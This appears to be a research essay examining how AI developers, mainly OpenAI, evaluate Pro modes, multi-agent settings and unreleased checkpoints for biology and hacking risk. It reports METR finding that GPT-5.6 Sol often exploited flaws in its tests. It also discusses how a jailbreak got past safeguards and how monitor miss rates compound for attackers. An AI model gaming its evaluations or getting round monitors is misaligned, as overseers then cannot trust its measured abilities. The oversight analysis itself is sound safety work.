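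The last column of the table shows how much a better selector could add. Ten attempts by standard Sol with a perfect selector would have scored about 54%, while Sol Pro scored 31.5%. Sol Pro's gain over standard Sol was about a ninth of the gain perfect selection would have offered, compared with a fifth for Terra Pro and over a third for Luna Pro. OpenAI has not published how many attempts pro mode makes, or whether it makes separate attempts at all, so part of the shortfall may come from making fewer than ten.

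However, the benchmark's design suggests that selection is a large part of the problem. Li and Ho built the problems so that a plausible but mistaken analysis gives a number clearly different from the correct one, and the model has no answer key to check it against. They found that models often detect a warning sign in the data but don't change their method. A selector built on the same model could easily make the same mistake when comparing the finished answers.

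On GeneBench-Pro, Luna Pro scored 23.6%, slightly above standard Terra's 23.3%, and Terra Pro came within 0.2 points of standard Sol. Pro mode therefore raised scores about as much as moving up one model size. That could matter for safeguards, because OpenAI runs classifiers on the internal activity of Sol and Terra but not of Luna. If Luna Pro also matched Terra on dangerous tasks, a user could get Terra's ability without those classifiers. GeneBench-Pro doesn't test dangerous tasks, so this possibility still needs to be checked.

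Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much extra computation the gains required, because Li and Ho omitted the token counts for the Pro runs, citing a lack of comparable accounting. The Decoder's *OpenAI's genomics paper accidentally reveals a Pro lineup it hasn't announced yet* suggests that OpenAI may have preferred not to share them. Without the counts, outsiders can't determine whether pro mode beats a single longer attempt that uses the same number of tokens. The comparison does seem to involve the same weights, since OpenAI describes the 31.5% as Sol's result with pro mode enabled.

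Differences between test runs can also be as large as the gain from extra computation. When OpenAI launched Astra, it gave standard Sol a GeneBench-Pro score of 32.3%, which is 3.6 points above the original figure and higher than Sol Pro's 31.5%. OpenAI did not explain the change in the announcement. A comparison between a standard and a Pro version is therefore reliable only if the evaluators tested both at about the same time and in the same way. No such comparison is possible yet for Astra, because OpenAI gave no separate scores for Astra Pro at launch, although it offers that version to Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers.

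### Several agents working together

Agents can also divide a task, with a lead agent splitting up the work, others doing the parts at the same time, and the lead agent combining the results. Dividing the work can solve tasks that repeated attempts cannot. If a job takes one agent eight hours and the time limit is two hours, every attempt by a single agent fails, so p is zero and the chance of success is zero for any k. Four agents could finish just in time if they split the job perfectly. In practice they lose time to coordination, and some jobs can't be divided because each step depends on the one before.

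OpenAI compared ultra, the four-agent setting of GPT-5.6, with a single Sol agent on three tests. Terminal-Bench 2.1 covers command-line work, BrowseComp covers searching the web for hard-to-find information, and SEC-Bench Pro covers vulnerabilities in the engines that run JavaScript in browsers.

| Test | One agent | Four agents | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
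| BrowseComp | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

The gains of 2 to 3 points look small, partly because a single agent already solved most of the tasks. Ultra also reached its results in less time, which matters for any test with a time limit. On ExploitGym, for example, giving Sol six hours instead of two raised its score by 8.8 points, and extra agents might achieve some of that gain within two hours. OpenAI did not publish an ultra score for ExploitGym.

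SEC-Bench Pro is the most relevant of the three tests to dangerous capabilities. It has 183 tasks, so the gain there is about six more vulnerabilities, which is not much larger than chance variation. The gain may be small because a single agent can already run its own code, see that it failed and try again within one attempt. It therefore gets much of the benefit of a checkable result without any help.

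The grader may also have hidden part of the gain. OpenAI says in the Astra system card that the public grader it had used for SEC-Bench Pro could not trace the causes of crashes accurately enough, which capped scores, and that it has since improved the grading. In the Astra launch announcement, Sol scores 79.1% with one agent, well above ultra's earlier 74.3%. The change in grading probably accounts for much of that difference, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

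The default is four agents, but more can be used. OpenAI also plotted results for 16 agents on BrowseComp and SEC-Bench Pro, and it says that adding agents produced stronger results in less time. Ultra is available in OpenAI's coding product to anyone on a Plus plan or higher, and developers can build similar systems through a multi-agent feature. As a result, no version that people can use is obviously the strongest. Some of the safety testing for GPT-5.6 did involve more than one agent. SecureBio gave the model a long scientific task that required it to coordinate subordinate agents, and found that it could plan and complete the work.

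### Tests that count the best of several attempts

Some tests already count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so they measure part of what a version with parallel compute would add. Suppose a test counts the best of 12 attempts, and an untested version makes eight attempts for each answer and always selects the best one. The table shows the chance of success on a fairly easy task and on a very hard one.

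| One standard attempt | Best of 12, standard | One answer, stronger version | Best of 12, stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 83% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 11% | 8% | 62% |

In both rows, the best of 12 standard attempts beats a single answer from the stronger version, but that test doesn't cover an attacker who asks the stronger version 12 times, which amounts to 96 standard attempts. On the easy task, the extra attempts make little difference because the standard version already nearly always succeeds. On the hard task, they raise the chance of success from 11% to 62%, so the test on the standard version misses most of the danger.

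Counting the best of 12 attempts is also a poor measure of what a model can do on tasks that need longer reasoning or cooperation between agents, where every short attempt by a single agent fails. It can overstate the danger on tasks whose answers can't be checked quickly, because the test's grader always identifies the best attempt, which an attacker may not be able to do.

Evaluators often repeat a test only to get a more precise average, which doesn't capture the gain from choosing the best attempt. Readers therefore need to know how the attempts were combined. On ExploitBench, OpenAI runs five attempts at each vulnerability and credits the model with every stage of the attack that at least one attempt reached. On CVE-Bench, where a model must break into web applications, OpenAI runs three attempts and reports the average success rate per attempt. It chose the average partly because defenders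 may notice an attacker who tries the same thing many times. That reasoning applies to attacks on a live website, but someone who practises on a private copy of the software can fail any number of times without being noticed.

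## Using the standard model's results for the Pro version

A Pro version usually runs on the same weights as the standard model, so OpenAI has mostly relied on the standard model's safety results instead of testing Pro separately. The exceptions have varied by release. The few Pro results OpenAI has published suggest that Pro performs better than the standard model, which could matter when the standard model scores just below a capability threshold.

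### From o3-pro to GPT-5.4 Pro

When OpenAI released o3-pro, the predecessor of GPT-5 Pro, it published no separate system card and referred readers to the card for o3, on the grounds that both products use the same underlying model. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, replied that the point of a *system* card is that "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He accepted that OpenAI might have had reasons to skip a full assessment, such as test results that barely differed, but thought it should have said so. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the scores had presumably changed and wrote, "I want o3-pro on those charts." Neither man had evidence that o3-pro was dangerous, but both objected that readers could not tell whether OpenAI had tested it and found little difference or had not tested it at all.

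OpenAI explained its approach more fully with GPT-5, in August 2025. It called the standard model's safety results "strong proxies" for the Pro version and did not repeat those tests with parallel compute. Most of them concern behaviour, such as whether the model produces disallowed content, gives in to jailbreaks, flatters users or misrepresents its own work. OpenAI did run the biology tests on Pro as well, because parallel compute can raise some scores and the standard model was near the High threshold. It treated the standard model as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Since Pro is a setting of that model, the classification presumably covered it too.

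Those two reasons make it sensible to test Pro when extra computation might push the result over a threshold. OpenAI does not seem to have followed this rule consistently in public. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a co-author report finding no safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro, released on December 11, 2025, or for GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026.

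OpenAI already treated standard GPT-5.4 as High in both biology and cybersecurity, so a Pro test could not have raised it to High in either. But GPT-5.2 was apparently below High in cybersecurity, since OpenAI's list of earlier models it treated as High in that area begins with GPT-5.3-Codex. On 15 simulated network attacks, the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 8 and GPT-5.3-Codex in 12. If standard GPT-5.2 was anywhere near the threshold, the GPT-5 rule called for a hacking test of its Pro version. The simulations do allow for some repetition, since OpenAI counts an attack as a success if at least one of 16 attempts works.

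### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

Mahajan and a co-author discovered the missing results by accident. They were evaluating Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, with help from Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic. Claude ran LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the standard GPT-5.2, which cost them $6,000. Pro did noticeably better than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, it performed about as well without tools as Opus 4.6 did with them, at 78.3%. They looked for official results to compare and found none.

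They estimated that for about two months, until Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the best model for some biology work with both peaceful and harmful uses had no published safety tests. They did not give the standard model's score on the same questions, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

For GPT-5.4 Pro, they collected scores from the developers' own reports and compared it with the leading models from Google and Anthropic. (Google's "Pro" is the name of a model tier and does not refer to parallel compute.)

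| Test | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.4% | 94.3% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 42.7% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 58.7% | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 83.3% | 77.1% | 68.8% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 89.3% | 85.9% | 84.0% |

GPT-5.4 Pro led on four of the five rows, although its lead on GPQA Diamond is effectively a tie and the developers gave their models different tools for some tests. From these scores, Mahajan and a co-author expected it to also be the best available model on tests of virology and of biology work by AI agents. Their expectation is plausible, but they had no direct measurement of its performance on those tests.

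The table also doesn't compare GPT-5.4 Pro with standard GPT-5.4, which is the comparison that matters most here. A Pro version could outscore every rival and still be no more capable than the standard model that OpenAI had tested. Better evidence came later from GeneBench-Pro, where GPT-5.4 Pro scored nearly twice as high as the standard version.

The post called a catastrophic risk from GPT-5.4 Pro highly unlikely, largely because OpenAI's safeguards, such as its classifiers for weapons-related content, would apply to it. Its main complaints were that the release set a bad precedent and gave researchers a false picture of current risks. Mahajan and a co-author also said they would bet significant money that OpenAI had not tested Pro internally as thoroughly as the standard model, though outsiders have no way to check this.

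After a reader pointed out what OpenAI had said about o3-pro, they found a similar passage in the GPT-5 card and added a prominent correction. They conceded that the practice was older than they had thought, that other people had noticed it before, and that Pro was probably software around the standard model rather than a separate model. They agreed that "system" would have been a better word than "model" in their headline claim. But they kept their recommendations, because the complete system can still be much more capable than the model alone. They noted that OpenAI charges far more for Pro and lists it separately for developers, which suggests the company also considers the difference important.

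The correction removes the impression that OpenAI had released new weights with no published tests, but it doesn't show how much the surrounding software adds.

### What OpenAI found when it tested GPT-5.5 Pro

Seven weeks after the launch of GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI again treated the standard model's results as strong proxies for Pro's, but tested Pro separately where it judged that the Pro setting could materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed. The card reports Pro's results on two biology tests and one hacking test, and explains why OpenAI left Pro out of another.

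On the multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, standard GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80% when OpenAI excluded refusals. Pro scored 81.67%. OpenAI left Pro's result off the chart and reported it in a sentence underneath, so a reader who looked only at the chart would have missed that a version on sale had exceeded the baseline.

Pro's score of 81.67% is weak evidence that its true accuracy is above the baseline. The test has 60 questions, so Pro answered 49 correctly, and the baseline is 48. The 95% confidence interval for Pro's score runs from about 70% to 89%. A model whose true accuracy was 78% would get 49 or more right about three times in ten.

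Pro may also have scored higher because it refused less often, not because it knew more. OpenAI did not break down Pro's score. Under the more cautious count, which treats refusals as correct, both standard GPT-5.5 and Pro pass the baseline. OpenAI mentions in the GPT-5.6 card that GPT-5.5 scored higher than Terra's 84.1% by this count.

The other biology result is harder to dismiss. It comes from tests of basic biochemistry, including the structure of molecules, the effects of mutations on proteins, the products of chemical reactions and the relationships between DNA sequences. OpenAI considers these skills correlated with biological risk, though it does not think they contribute to it directly. Before testing, it decided that a 30% increase over GPT-5.4's score would call for further investigation.

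| Model | Score | Gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 30.97% | n/a |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.32% | 1.35 points |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.26% | 8.29 points |

In its written conclusion, OpenAI called the improvement modest and cited only the 1.35 points that standard GPT-5.5 gained over GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 Pro gained about six times as much over GPT-5.4, and 6.94 points of that gain came from switching from standard GPT-5.5 to Pro.

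Whether Pro came close to triggering an investigation depends on what "30%" means. If it means 30 percentage points, a model would have to reach 60.97%, nearly double the GPT-5.4 score, and Pro scored far below that. If it means 30% of the earlier score, the trigger was 40.26%, and Pro scored exactly one point below that. OpenAI compares the 1.35-point difference directly with the 30%, so it probably meant percentage points. A developer that sets such a trigger in advance should specify whether it means percentage points or a percentage of the earlier score.

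OpenAI did not publish the number of questions or a margin of error. If it had given each version its own set of questions once and marked each answer right or wrong, it would have needed about 370 questions per version for the 6.94-point gap to be statistically significant, and about 9,000 for the 1.35-point gap. OpenAI probably used the same questions for both versions, which reduces the number needed. The gain from Pro is therefore much more likely to be real than the gain between generations, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm either.

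The comparison's baseline is also flawed. OpenAI ran this test to estimate how much risk GPT-5.5 added beyond that of models already available, which included GPT-5.4 Pro. Using standard GPT-5.4 as the baseline could overstate the risk added by GPT-5.5 Pro, while leaving out GPT-5.5 Pro understates the risk added by the launch. Comparing the two Pro versions would have avoided both problems, but OpenAI gave no score for GPT-5.4 Pro.

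On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can break into web applications, both GPT-5.5 versions scored slightly higher than earlier models. OpenAI ran only 34 challenges, so each is worth about 3 percentage points and small differences mean little.

OpenAI did not run its capture-the-flag hacking challenges on Pro because the standard model had saturated them. This was reasonable for that test, but saturation is also a reason to find harder challenges. By July, OpenAI had assembled 63 challenges that an earlier model had rarely solved even with a lot of computation, and standard GPT-5.5 scored 88.1% on them. A Pro version could have shown a gain of up to 12 points on that set.

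None of these results affected the High classifications, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in both biology and cybersecurity. A Pro result could have mattered more for Critical. The GPT-5.5 card includes two biology tests that OpenAI later used as indicators for Critical. One involves picking which of five proteins binds, and the other involves designing DNA. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had minimal ability at the first and fell far short of the threshold on the second. It discussed only the standard model.

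OpenAI later changed the thresholds for GPT-5.6, raising the one for DNA design from an 80% win rate to 90% and lowering the one for picking proteins from 50% to 30%. Guessing gives 20% on the protein test, so the new threshold is only 10 points above chance. A Pro gain as large as the one in biochemistry would cover most of those 10 points, although nobody has shown that parallel compute helps with this task.

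### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI does not mention Sol Pro or the multi-agent ultra setting in the text of the GPT-5.6 card, or repeat the statement about strong proxies. It describes a family of three models and plots their scores against reasoning effort, so the plots leave out the gain from running several attempts or agents.

OpenAI did publish results for the stronger settings elsewhere. Its launch announcement listed ultra's score on SEC-Bench Pro, and the GeneBench-Pro paper covered the Pro versions of all three models. Readers could learn more about how much these settings add to hacking or biology skills from those two sources than from the text of the safety report.

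In the revised machine-learning engineering test in the card, which has 72 problems, OpenAI used a stronger setup only for comparison. It first produced a range of strong solutions with software that uses extra computation, then ranked the solutions that models wrote without this software against these strong ones. This ranking shows how close an ordinary run comes to a well-resourced one. But the assessment of AI self-improvement also needs to consider the well-resourced runs, since someone trying to automate research would use whatever works best.

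The safety overview that opens the GPT-6 Astra card does not distinguish Astra Pro from the standard version. OpenAI later added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another on dots, which are always-on agents that run on Astra. As of September 29, the card's change log contained no similar entry for Astra Pro. The appendix on dots shows that OpenAI is willing to document a product separately even when it runs on an existing model.

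Astra has already reached Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so testing Pro could not raise that classification. Testing could still show whether the safeguards are adequate for what Pro can do.

### When the standard model's results are enough

A reader of *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* suggested what OpenAI's reasoning might be. Safety tests should establish that a model is safe to release even if a malicious user builds software around it. If the model passes, OpenAI's own software around it should be safe too.

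The argument is sound if the tests used software at least as helpful as Pro's. OpenAI's tests for Critical hacking ability probably did. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 through the same kind of long, parallel hacking campaigns as Sol, and supervised and redirected the campaigns as they ran. A Pro subscriber asking for one answer gets less help, so standard GPT-5.5's failure to produce a complete attack is good evidence that GPT-5.5 Pro wouldn't produce one for that subscriber either. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who builds an equally long campaign around Pro.

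OpenAI's question-and-answer tests in biology offer no comparable assurance. OpenAI tried various prompts and software for its capability tests, but did not report combining the standard model's parallel attempts on the laboratory questions. Outside evaluators would also struggle to reproduce Pro exactly because, as the same reader noted, OpenAI does not show developers the model's full reasoning. Pro's selector may be able to compare the complete reasoning behind each attempt, while an outsider's imitation can compare only the finished answers or summaries. If so, the imitation could perform worse. OpenAI could avoid this problem by testing Pro directly.

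The standard model's results are also enough if testing Pro could not change the decision. Omitting Pro, like omitting any version, matters only when the standard model scores below a threshold that Pro would reach. Pro's gain over the standard model ranged from 2.8 to 8.5 points across several generations on GeneBench-Pro, and was 6.9 points on OpenAI's biochemistry tests. A standard score within about 10 points below a threshold is therefore a good reason to test Pro, though this is only a rough guide because the gain depends heavily on the task.

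Some narrow gaps may be hard to close. On the test of how well viral shells package, OpenAI reported a correlation of 0.529 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 0.071 below the mark for Critical and only 0.001 above GPT-5.5's result. If a new generation improved the result that little, parallel attempts might not help much either. Extra computation can also lower a score. On a test of training small language models, OpenAI found that higher reasoning effort sometimes led models to tailor their work too narrowly to the evaluation, which hurt performance.

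This comparison requires a numerical threshold, and OpenAI has not published one for AI self-improvement. It defines High as roughly the ability of a strong mid-career research engineer and ruled this out for GPT-5.5, again discussing only the standard model's results. On 20 difficult problems from OpenAI's own research, the best of the three models it compared scored 5.8%, about one problem. Part of the very wide margin this seemed to leave for Pro came from the test itself, which OpenAI later dropped after finding that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. On another test, with 41 real bugs from research experiments, GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%. Without a threshold for either test, outsiders can't judge whether a higher score from Pro would have mattered.

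### Why the same weights can behave differently

OpenAI's claim that the standard model's results are "strong proxies" for Pro's covers behaviour as well as ability. Because Pro uses the same weights as the standard model, each of its attempts probably behaves the same way, but its final answer also depends on how it selects or combines those attempts.

On a set of deliberately difficult conversations involving requests for help with violent crime, standard GPT-5.5 avoided an unsafe answer 97.9% of the time, so 2.1% of its answers were unsafe. Suppose that a Pro version makes eight independent attempts at each answer and a selector picks one. If the selector picks an unsafe answer whenever there is one, perhaps because it scores compliance as helpfulness, the unsafe rate rises to 15.6% (1 − 0.979^8). If it picks a safe answer whenever there is one, the rate falls almost to zero. If instead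 the unsafe answers all come from the same few conversations, where every attempt fails, the rate stays at 2.1% whichever attempt the selector picks.

These are extreme cases, and OpenAI has not published how Pro chooses its answers, so outsiders can't tell which is closest. Pro could be safer than the standard model. OpenAI could find out by running the same conversations through both versions. The accidental LAB-Bench run suggests that testing a Pro version costs thousands of dollars, which may deter a small research group but is little for a company that sells the product. Staff time before a launch may be a more serious constraint. If so, OpenAI could still test a random sample of conversations and publish the difference between the versions with its margin of error.

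### Classifying the whole family at the higher level

A developer that doesn't know exactly how capable its Pro version is can apply the higher classification to the whole family. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI classified smaller models as High for the first time. It treated Sol, Terra and Luna as High in both biology and cybersecurity, partly because all three passed its threshold for High on the new capture-the-flag challenges. Under a family-wide classification, a version that nobody tested still gets High safeguards.

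Stricter safeguards also block legitimate work. OpenAI says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and that they can interfere with harmless use. The company lets people in ChatGPT and its coding product retry a blocked request on a less capable model. A developer that classified every small model as High without evidence would block users' legitimate work while reducing the risk very little.

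The case is stronger for a Pro version because it has the same weights as a model that already qualifies. Some safeguards should also carry over easily. OpenAI trains separate classifiers to monitor each model's internal activity, because activity patterns differ between models. A classifier trained on Sol should therefore work better on Sol Pro than on Terra, as long as it monitors every attempt Pro makes.

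A High classification doesn't guarantee that the same safeguards work equally well for both versions. OpenAI's safeguards rely partly on attackers needing many steps. OpenAI says a model takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges to give useful help with a cyberattack, so the effort required rises rapidly for an attacker who must get around the safeguards each time. If Pro gets more done in each exchange, the attacker has to get around them less often.

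For example, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set and missed 19.4%. If each request has that chance of getting through, independently of the others, an attacker who needs five requests gets all of them through 0.03% of the time. An attacker who needs three succeeds 0.7% of the time, about 27 times as often. The real difference would probably be smaller, because an attacker who finds a reliable jailbreak can use it again. But the example shows why a developer should test the safeguards on Pro even if its classification is already settled.

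A developer can depend less on classifications by applying some safeguards to every version. OpenAI monitors Astra in all external use that involves tools, looking for signs that the model is acting against its instructions or the user's interests. This monitoring includes Astra Pro, whether or not OpenAI has measured how much more capable it is than the standard version.

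## When the tested checkpoint is not the released one

Unlike pro mode, further training changes a model's weights, and developers often continue it until shortly before release. A safety test that begins weeks earlier may therefore cover a checkpoint that the public never uses. The released version will usually be stronger, because the extra training aims to improve the model.

### The release timetable

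Outside evaluators need days or weeks to test a model and write up the results, and the developer then has to consider those results before deciding on the release. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, 2026, two weeks before OpenAI published the system card. A developer can stop training while the evaluators work, which may delay the launch, or it can keep training and let them test an earlier checkpoint. Different evaluators had different versions of GPT-5.5.

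| Evaluator | Subject | Version of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Biology and hacking | A "representative" launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Hacking | A "representative" launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | A "representative" checkpoint of the final model, compared with an earlier one |
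| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | Final checkpoints |

OpenAI did not explain what makes a checkpoint "representative". In a later report, OpenAI used the word for "near-final" checkpoints of GPT-5.6, so a representative checkpoint may not have the same weights as the released model.

Two weeks of ordinary progress would make little difference. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, measures hacking ability by how long a task would take a human expert. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of task leading models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, two weeks would add about 7%, well within the measurement error. But the trend averages over many models, and the last weeks of one model's training could add much more or much less.

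Developers can avoid the mismatch by finalizing the weights early. OpenAI gave the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol to METR, a research nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own. METR (2026) published its results on June 26, 13 days before the general launch. Even so, METR could not get a reliable score because Sol often exploited flaws in the tests. METR estimated that Sol could complete 11.3-hour tasks half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of over 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

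Safeguards can also change after testers have seen them. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration fault.

### The o1 system card

OpenAI released o1, one of its first reasoning models, in December 2024. Readers of the system card soon noticed that o1 often scored lower than o1-preview, the version it replaced. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that OpenAI had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which did not follow instructions as well as the released model. He said he was not sure why the company hadn't communicated this better.

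In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had published a weaker model's results under the released model's name. He had written a full review of the card before he noticed this. On December 11 he asked OpenAI which results applied to the released o1 and which to o1 pro, its more expensive version. Two days later he had received no substantive reply.

Mowshowitz probably overgeneralized in taking almost the whole card to be about the earlier checkpoint. Roon's explanation covered only the Preparedness tests, which measure dangerous capabilities. According to a later edition of the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI ran its main tests of disallowed content and jailbreaks on the released model, and the Preparedness tests and external red-teaming on a near-final checkpoint. OpenAI described the changes between the two as incremental improvements in following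 formats and instructions, and judged that the earlier results still applied to the released model.

The mismatch therefore affected the tests that mattered most for severe risks. Better instruction-following can also raise scores on those tests considerably, since a model that misuses a tool may fail a task it could otherwise have done. In its tests of o1, METR estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, for reasons such as incorrect tool use. If a model fails 60% of its tasks and 70% of those failures are spurious, a later checkpoint that turns half of the spurious failures into successes would raise the score from 40% to 61% without any new knowledge.

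Roon's defence was that the Preparedness tests are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities. A weaker checkpoint's score is enough to certify that only if the model is far below the threshold.

OpenAI rated o1 Medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Low risk for autonomy and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz thought o1 might belong in Medium in more areas but would have been surprised if it had reached High. He was more concerned that the same mistakes could hide a High capability in a later model.

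### SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5

SecureBio found that the later of the two GPT-5.5 checkpoints it tested was the best model, or among the best, on tests of expert biology knowledge, and that it beat every human expert score. On tests of longer tasks, the checkpoint did about as well as models already on the market, although frequent refusals made one of those tests hard to interpret.

OpenAI published no scores for the earlier checkpoint. If it had, readers could have compared the two checkpoints to see whether the model was still improving fast shortly before launch, which would have helped them judge how much the remaining training might have added.

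According to OpenAI, the tested checkpoints "differ slightly from the deployed model", and SecureBio planned to repeat the tests on the deployed model and report any differences "as needed". On May 31, more than five weeks after the launch, the system card contained no results from a rerun. SecureBio may not have repeated the tests, or it may have found nothing worth reporting.

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a news article, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 59.7% on SecureBio's World-Class Bio, a test of advanced bioengineering knowledge. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails scored 68.3%. The article does not specify which GPT-5.5 checkpoint was tested. If it was a pre-release checkpoint, some of the 8.6-point gain may have come from the last of GPT-5.5's training rather than the new generation. Some could also come from fewer refusals, since the Sol version had no guardrails.

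OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology, so the uncertainty matters only for the conclusion that it was not Critical, and only if the deployed model was much stronger than the ones SecureBio tested.

### AISI's two tests of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI has published results for two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and gave access to only roughly 50 companies, mainly so they could find and fix flaws in their software.

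The main test was the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI later used on GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

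Ten attempts with each checkpoint are too few to show that the newer one was better. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

A second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, adds to the evidence. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, the two simulations together give a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual threshold of 0.05.

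Better evidence comes from *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found that the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger. It estimated that the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Since the early checkpoint was so close to GPT-5.5, the two checkpoints differed by roughly four months of normal progress. This estimate is loose because the intervals are wide and not every benchmark covered both checkpoints.

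The second checkpoint AISI tested was the one Anthropic had given its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Epoch AI dates that release to April 7. AISI's first results therefore described a weaker model than the one companies were already using, and the public learned of the difference only in May. Epoch AI thinks having two checkpoints helps explain why some people concluded that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

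### Three results for GPT-5.5

The published results for GPT-5.5 on AISI's corporate network attack also differ. The GPT-5.5 system card reports 1 success in 10 attempts, AISI's May post reports 3 in 10, and the GPT-5.6 system card reports 2 in 10. Neither OpenAI nor AISI explains the difference in these documents.

AISI may have tested different versions. It had both the launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals, and a model that refuses less could complete more attacks. The Decoder labels the OpenAI model in AISI's May results as GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate version for security work, but AISI itself calls it GPT-5.5. Steady improvement of a single model does not explain the difference well, because the figure OpenAI published in July is lower than AISI's May figure.

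Chance alone could explain all three results. A model that completes the attack in 20% of attempts has a 38% chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts, and a 32% chance of succeeding at least three times. The difference between 1 and 3 successes is weak evidence that anything about the model changed (p = 0.58). Still, AISI and OpenAI could have removed the ambiguity by naming the checkpoint and date for each set of attempts.

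### Updates after release

A model can also change after its launch while its safety report stays the same. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI replaced the models in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. OpenAI's coding product and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions, so people were using two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol at the same time.

OpenAI published a new report for the updated model but repeated only some of the capability tests.

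| Area | Testing for the August versions | OpenAI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | All four tests | High, with both models above three of the four marks |
| Biology, Critical | Two of three tests | Not Critical |
| Hacking | Tests of near-final checkpoints | High, but not Critical |
| AI self-improvement | No new tests | Not High |

OpenAI had a sound reason to skip the third Critical biology test, on viral shells. Its rule requires a model to reach the threshold on at least two of the three tests. The August models had already fallen short on the other two, so a high score on the third could not have changed the classification.

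The case for the hacking results is weaker. OpenAI says it added no new training designed to improve hacking between the tested checkpoints and the final models. But training with another purpose can also help with hacking, as better instruction-following could have done for o1. OpenAI lists its long campaigns against well-defended software as the test for Critical, yet it reports no new campaign with the August models. It ruled out Critical because the August models' measured abilities were similar to those of the July versions.

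The results OpenAI did publish show no sign of a jump in capability. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, the August Sol checkpoint succeeded in 10 of 12 scenarios, and GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 11 of the same 12. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI relied on Sol performing similarly to the July version in "several intelligence evaluations", which it did not name.

Updates can also make a model safer. On a test of requests for biology help that could have peaceful or harmful uses, the July version of Sol gave unsafe answers 8.9% of the time and the August version 5.5%. But OpenAI considers the two versions about equal overall on its biology refusal tests.

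Some changes are visible only when two reports are compared. In its launch report for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that its comparison scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from earlier figures. In GPT-5.5's own card in April, OpenAI reported that 2.1% of the model's answers in difficult conversations about violent crime were unsafe. In the GPT-5.6 card in July, it put GPT-5.5's figure at 6.0%. The scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on the same test did not change.

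OpenAI may have changed GPT-5.5 in the meantime, or the grading may have changed. OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores vary somewhat between runs. Without results for the April snapshot under the July grading, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from changes to the model.

### Models used only inside the company

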